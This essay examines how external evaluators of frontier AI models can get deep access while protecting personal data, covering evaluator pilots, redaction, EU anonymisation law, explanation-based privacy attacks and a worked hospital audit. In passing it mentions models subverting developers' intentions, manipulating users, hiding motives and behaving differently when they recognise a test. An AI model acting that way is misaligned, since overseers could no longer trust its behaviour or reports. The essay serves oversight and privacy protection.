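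A month later, OpenAI announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, also says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access falls short of employee level.

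*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's list of what evaluators may receive, depending on their task. The list includes training data, monitoring systems and model checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. An evaluator may be able to use a checkpoint without having a copy of the file. METR, for example, will sample from checkpoints (generate text with them). The table shows the access that OpenAI and Transluce have described for three of the evaluators.

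| Evaluator | Models | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected public and unreleased models, training checkpoints | Relevant training data, evaluation results, behaviour flagged by monitors |
| METR | Checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Transcripts from training and tests in that run, monitoring records |
| Transluce | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only | Raw chains of thought, transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs |

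Goodfire's researchers will analyze the models' internals to help monitor and debug training, so they are the most likely of the four groups to work with activations.

Some of these records could contain personal data. Apollo will assess whether models tried to subvert their developers' intentions during internal use, so the flagged behaviour may come from conversations with OpenAI's own staff. An employee might have pasted a colleague's email or a customer's complaint into one of them. Transluce describes its access, staffing, funding and publication rights but doesn't mention personal data or user traffic, so it's unclear whether its transcripts include users' messages or whether OpenAI removes names first.

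### What companies can remove from reports

A company's right to redact a report can keep personal data from the public, but not from the evaluators, who have already read the evidence. So far, commercial secrecy seems to be the main reason for redactions. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other AI developers. METR kept the right to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether the findings depended significantly on it.

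OpenAI may ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. The full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo's terms, as Mowshowitz quotes them, also allow requests to redact confidential information, but not requests made simply because a finding is unfavourable.

A patient's name is non-public information, so a company could presumably remove it under any of these terms. But if one broad category covers both names and trade secrets, readers can't tell which the company removed. It would help if companies gave a short reason for each redaction, as Anthropic did in an earlier project that also involved METR.

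### Research on conversations that nobody outside sees

Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes a pilot with METR and research groups at Stanford and Oxford. The researchers wrote questions such as "what task is the user working on?" Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations per group, and a tool called Anthropic Insights sorted the open-ended answers into clusters and dropped any cluster with too few users or conversations. Anthropic's staff checked the remaining descriptions before sharing them. The outside researchers received only descriptions and counts, not the conversations themselves. They had first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

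To test the protection, Anthropic gave the clusters to privacy researchers at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to identify users. They identified nobody, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster.

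Counts can also reveal groups smaller than the minimum size. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. If the only other category is high, exactly one conversation must show high frustration. The company considers this a privacy harm only if it leads to a disclosure about an identifiable person, small group or organisation.

This method works better for studying common uses of Claude than for finding rare failures. If a model manipulated three users out of 250,000, a minimum cluster size would probably remove those conversations from the results. An auditor would need a different procedure for these cases, such as having company staff review flagged conversations and report what they find.

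### When a model counts as anonymous

European data protection law covers personal data, which is information about an identified or identifiable person. If a model contains none, the company that holds it has no duties under that law for the weights themselves. Under Opinion 28/2024 of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national data protection authorities, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if two risks are both "insignificant": that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, and that someone could obtain such data through queries (EDPB, 2024). Authorities must consider every means that someone is reasonably likely to use, and they judge each model individually.

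In a discussion paper published a few months earlier, Hamburg's data protection authority had instead argued that a language model stores no personal data, because training breaks text into tokens and keeps only statistical relationships between them. On this view, the law still applies to training and to the model's outputs, but not to storing the model.

The Hamburg argument is about the form in which a model holds information, while the EDPB asks what information someone can extract from it. The EDPB's approach fits the experimental evidence better. Llama 3.1 70B can write out nearly all of a *Harry Potter* book, so breaking text into tokens doesn't prevent storage.

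Nikolaou and colleagues argue that stored activations deserve the same protection as the user's text, because an attacker can reconstruct the prompt from them. An auditor should therefore need the same permission to receive activations from a real conversation as to receive the conversation itself.

In July 2026 the EDPB published draft guidelines on anonymisation that affect evaluators more directly. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), they follow a ruling by the EU's highest court that identifiability depends on whose perspective one takes. The same data may therefore be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another (Sidley, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, 2026). A file of hidden states might be anonymous for someone who cannot invert them, but it would probably be personal data for an evaluator with access to the model.

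When one organisation handles data for another, whether the data counts as personal depends on the perspective of the organisation giving the instructions. An evaluator working under an AI company's instructions would therefore be handling personal data whenever the company could identify the people in it. An evaluator that chooses its own questions might instead be legally responsible in its own right, so the evaluator and the company should agree which arrangement applies before anyone opens a file.

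A confidentiality agreement wouldn't make the data anonymous. The draft accepts a small risk of identification if identifying someone would take disproportionate time, cost or effort, or if the law forbids it. But according to Van Bael & Bellis (2026), a contractual ban carries less weight than a legal one. Even a legal ban may not be enough. According to Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation*, authorities will assume that people obey the law unless there is enough evidence of a concrete risk, such as weak enforcement or a history of breaches.

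### How a new tool can change a model's legal status

A test based on the means likely to be used to extract personal data can give a different result later, even if the model hasn't changed. According to a summary of Opinion 28/2024 by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a developer has to show with evidence that model inversion and other attacks can't extract personal data used in training. The strength of that evidence depends on the attacks the developer tried.

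SIPIT recovered a short prompt from hidden states more than 100 times faster than a search that tried tokens in random order. If a similar speedup made training records easy to extract from weights, a developer could no longer argue that extraction takes disproportionate effort. The EDPB (2026) also considers means that someone can use only through a third party, so a tool could matter legally even if the person who wants the data can't run it.

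A tool exposes personal data only if it recovers information about people. Model diffing might reveal that a model was trained on cardiology letters, but this doesn't identify any patient. The most serious attacks would extract exact records or reliably infer a fact about a named person.

A developer can repeat leakage tests when better attacks appear. Differential privacy gives more durable evidence if its guarantee covers everything a person contributed to the training data, but VaultGemma's guarantee does not.

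### Five routes to an explanation

The right precautions depend on how an attacker would obtain the revealing information. Oksuz and colleagues distinguish five routes. The table matches each route to controls, including some of theirs and some specific to audits.

| Route | Example | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| The service returns an explanation | A bank shows Shapley values with each decision | Less detailed explanations, query limits for each user |
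| The attacker works one out from predictions | Someone trains a copy of the model and explains the copy | Less detailed predictions, tests with explanations switched off |
| Another person's explanation leaks | A thief obtains an auditor's saved descriptions of conversations | Encryption, access limits, early deletion |
| The attacker has privileged access | An insider computes gradients on patient records | On-site tools, secure enclaves, synthetic or consented inputs, aggregate outputs |
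| Someone publishes a general explanation of the model | A company releases a verbalizer trained on a private model | Leakage tests before release |

A control that blocks one route to personal data can leave another open. MemGuard, for example, alters a model's confidence scores to make membership inference harder. Oksuz and colleagues report that attacks using the model's explanations still reached an AUC of 0.872 to 0.885 against MemGuard, because it leaves those explanations unchanged. An attacker can also weaken query limits by spreading requests over many accounts.

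Auditors mostly need to worry about privileged access. *On-site tools* let them work on the company's machines without taking files away, as METR does at Anthropic and Transluce will at OpenAI. This makes copying harder, but the auditors can still read whatever appears on the screen. A *secure enclave* is a protected area of a computer that hides data even from most of the machine's own software. It can run an agreed program on private records and release only the result. The program needs careful review, because the enclave won't stop it from printing every patient's name instead of an average.

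*Synthetic inputs*, such as messages from invented patients, don't expose any real user's query, but a model might still complete an invented letter with a real person's details from its training data. *Consented inputs*, such as conversations from users who have opted in, are more realistic, but they may include details about a spouse or a patient who didn't consent.

Removing a sensitive field from the data may do little to keep it private. Oksuz and colleagues describe experiments by Duddu and Boutet, who inferred attributes such as race or sex from explanations even when the model never received those attributes as inputs. This was possible because other features were correlated with them. An auditor who deletes "nationality" from a table should still check whether the remaining columns reveal it.

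Auditors need *retention limits* for saved explanations and activations. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a strict version for eligible business customers, in which the company doesn't keep their prompts and responses after processing a request. This prevents anyone from later stealing those records from OpenAI, but it also prevents auditors from studying them. OpenAI acknowledges that some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions, and it is previewing a safety system that would look for these risks while complying with the policy.

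The evaluator METR (2026) reported in February that it restricts each model's transcripts to the people evaluating that model, logs activity on most of its platforms and periodically reviews who has access. METR designed these measures to protect AI companies' secrets, but most would protect personal data equally well. The measures don't cover when an evaluator should delete a person's messages, or what it should do if that person asks for a copy.

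### How much access an audit needs

*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors need to do more than query a model. Auditors who have its weights can use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures, examine its internal computation and fine-tune it to bring out hidden abilities. Information about the training data and methods helps them decide where to look. The paper also argues that technical, physical and legal safeguards can reduce the risk of leaks.

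Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a company may use a model internally long before release, so outsiders who test only the final version can miss the most dangerous period. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. And a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, which weakens audits that rely only on invented prompts.

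Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, agree to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access to test their riskiest models. Data protection law still applies, so a company can't cite the code as a reason to give evaluators more personal data than they need.

One reason to restrict access is that every additional copy of a record is another that someone can steal. In August, METR (2026) reported two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in May, other attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses. An evaluator that works with several AI companies is an attractive target, and storing real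 conversations would make it more attractive.

Auditors can also have deep access to a model without access to people's records. Casper and colleagues' strongest arguments are for access to weights, gradients and fine-tuning, which auditors can use with invented inputs. Anthropic's auditing agents sometimes found a model's hidden motive without any training data, but most of those attempts failed, and searching the right documents worked much better. Banning the use of training data would therefore make some audits much weaker. It would be better to let auditors send searches to the company and ask for particular records only when the results justify it.

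Apollo's concerns about internal use are harder to address this way, because invented prompts can't show what a model did in its past work with employees. Auditors may need actual transcripts for that. They could start with the transcripts that monitors have flagged, add a small random sample to check what the monitors missed, and read them all on the company's machines.

### From a question to the least revealing tool

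Suppose a hospital has fine-tuned an open model on its patient letters and uses it to answer messages from patients. Auditors want to know whether the model gives less urgent advice when it infers that a patient is foreign. They can do most of this work without any of the letters, messages or activations.

The auditors begin with 1,000 pairs of invented messages. Both messages in a pair describe the same symptoms, but one contains small signs that the writer's first language is Russian. The hospital runs the messages through the model, and the auditors compare how urgently each answer tells the patient to seek care. They also repeat some messages unchanged to measure how much the advice varies by chance. If none of the 1,000 pairs shows a difference, the true rate of differences for messages like these is very probably below 0.3%. If many do, the auditors have answered the question using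 outputs alone.

Finding no differences might also mean that the model recognised it was being tested, or that the auditors chose the wrong signs. They can then train a linear probe on the activations to detect whether the model represents a writer as foreign. The probe returns one number per message, so it reveals far less than a verbalizer's description. A verbalizer is worth using if the auditors don't know which trait affects the advice, because it can name traits they hadn't thought of. The inputs are still invented, so no patient's message is at risk, but the descriptions could contain traces of the training letters. The auditors should check the descriptions on the hospital's machines before taking any away.

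The auditors need real messages to learn how often the problem occurs in practice. The hospital can run the probe on its own servers, using one message from each patient who has consented, and report only how many messages the probe flagged. A single activation can hold tens of thousands of bits, while the probe's yes-or-no result holds one, and the auditors don't see the result for any individual patient.

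They could still learn about one person by asking twice. If the count is 212 for all patients and 211 without Mr Petrov, the probe must have flagged his message. The hospital can prevent this by fixing the sample in advance and refusing repeat counts, or by adding random noise. For a count to which each person adds at most one, Laplace noise with a scale of $1/\varepsilon$ satisfies differential privacy. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, its standard deviation is

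$$\frac{\sqrt{2}}{\varepsilon} = \frac{1.41}{0.5} \approx 2.8$$

The noise added to protect privacy barely affects a count of 212 but would hide a count of 2, so rare problems need a different method. Ten such counts would use a total privacy budget of 5, which gives only weak protection in the worst case, so auditors should choose their questions carefully.

If the auditors find a problem, hospital staff can look for its cause by searching the training letters for the auditors' terms and reporting, for example, how often letters to Russian-speaking patients recommend waiting. The auditors need to read letters themselves only if the counts are puzzling, and then only some of them, on site and with names removed.

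A report that contains only the test results and a few large counts carries little risk. If the auditors also want to publish their verbalizer, they should first test how much it leaks. The hospital would fine-tune a copy of the model on the same kind of letters plus 200 invented patient records, and the auditors would build a verbalizer for it the same way they built the original. One team of testers would get the copy and its verbalizer, and another would get only the copy. Both teams would have the same amount of time and computing power. The difference in how many of the invented patients' details they recover is an estimate of how much extra information the verbalizer leaks.

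After the audit, the hospital deletes the activations from real messages and any copies of letters made for the auditors. It keeps the invented messages, the probe and the code so another auditor can repeat most of the work after the model is next updated.
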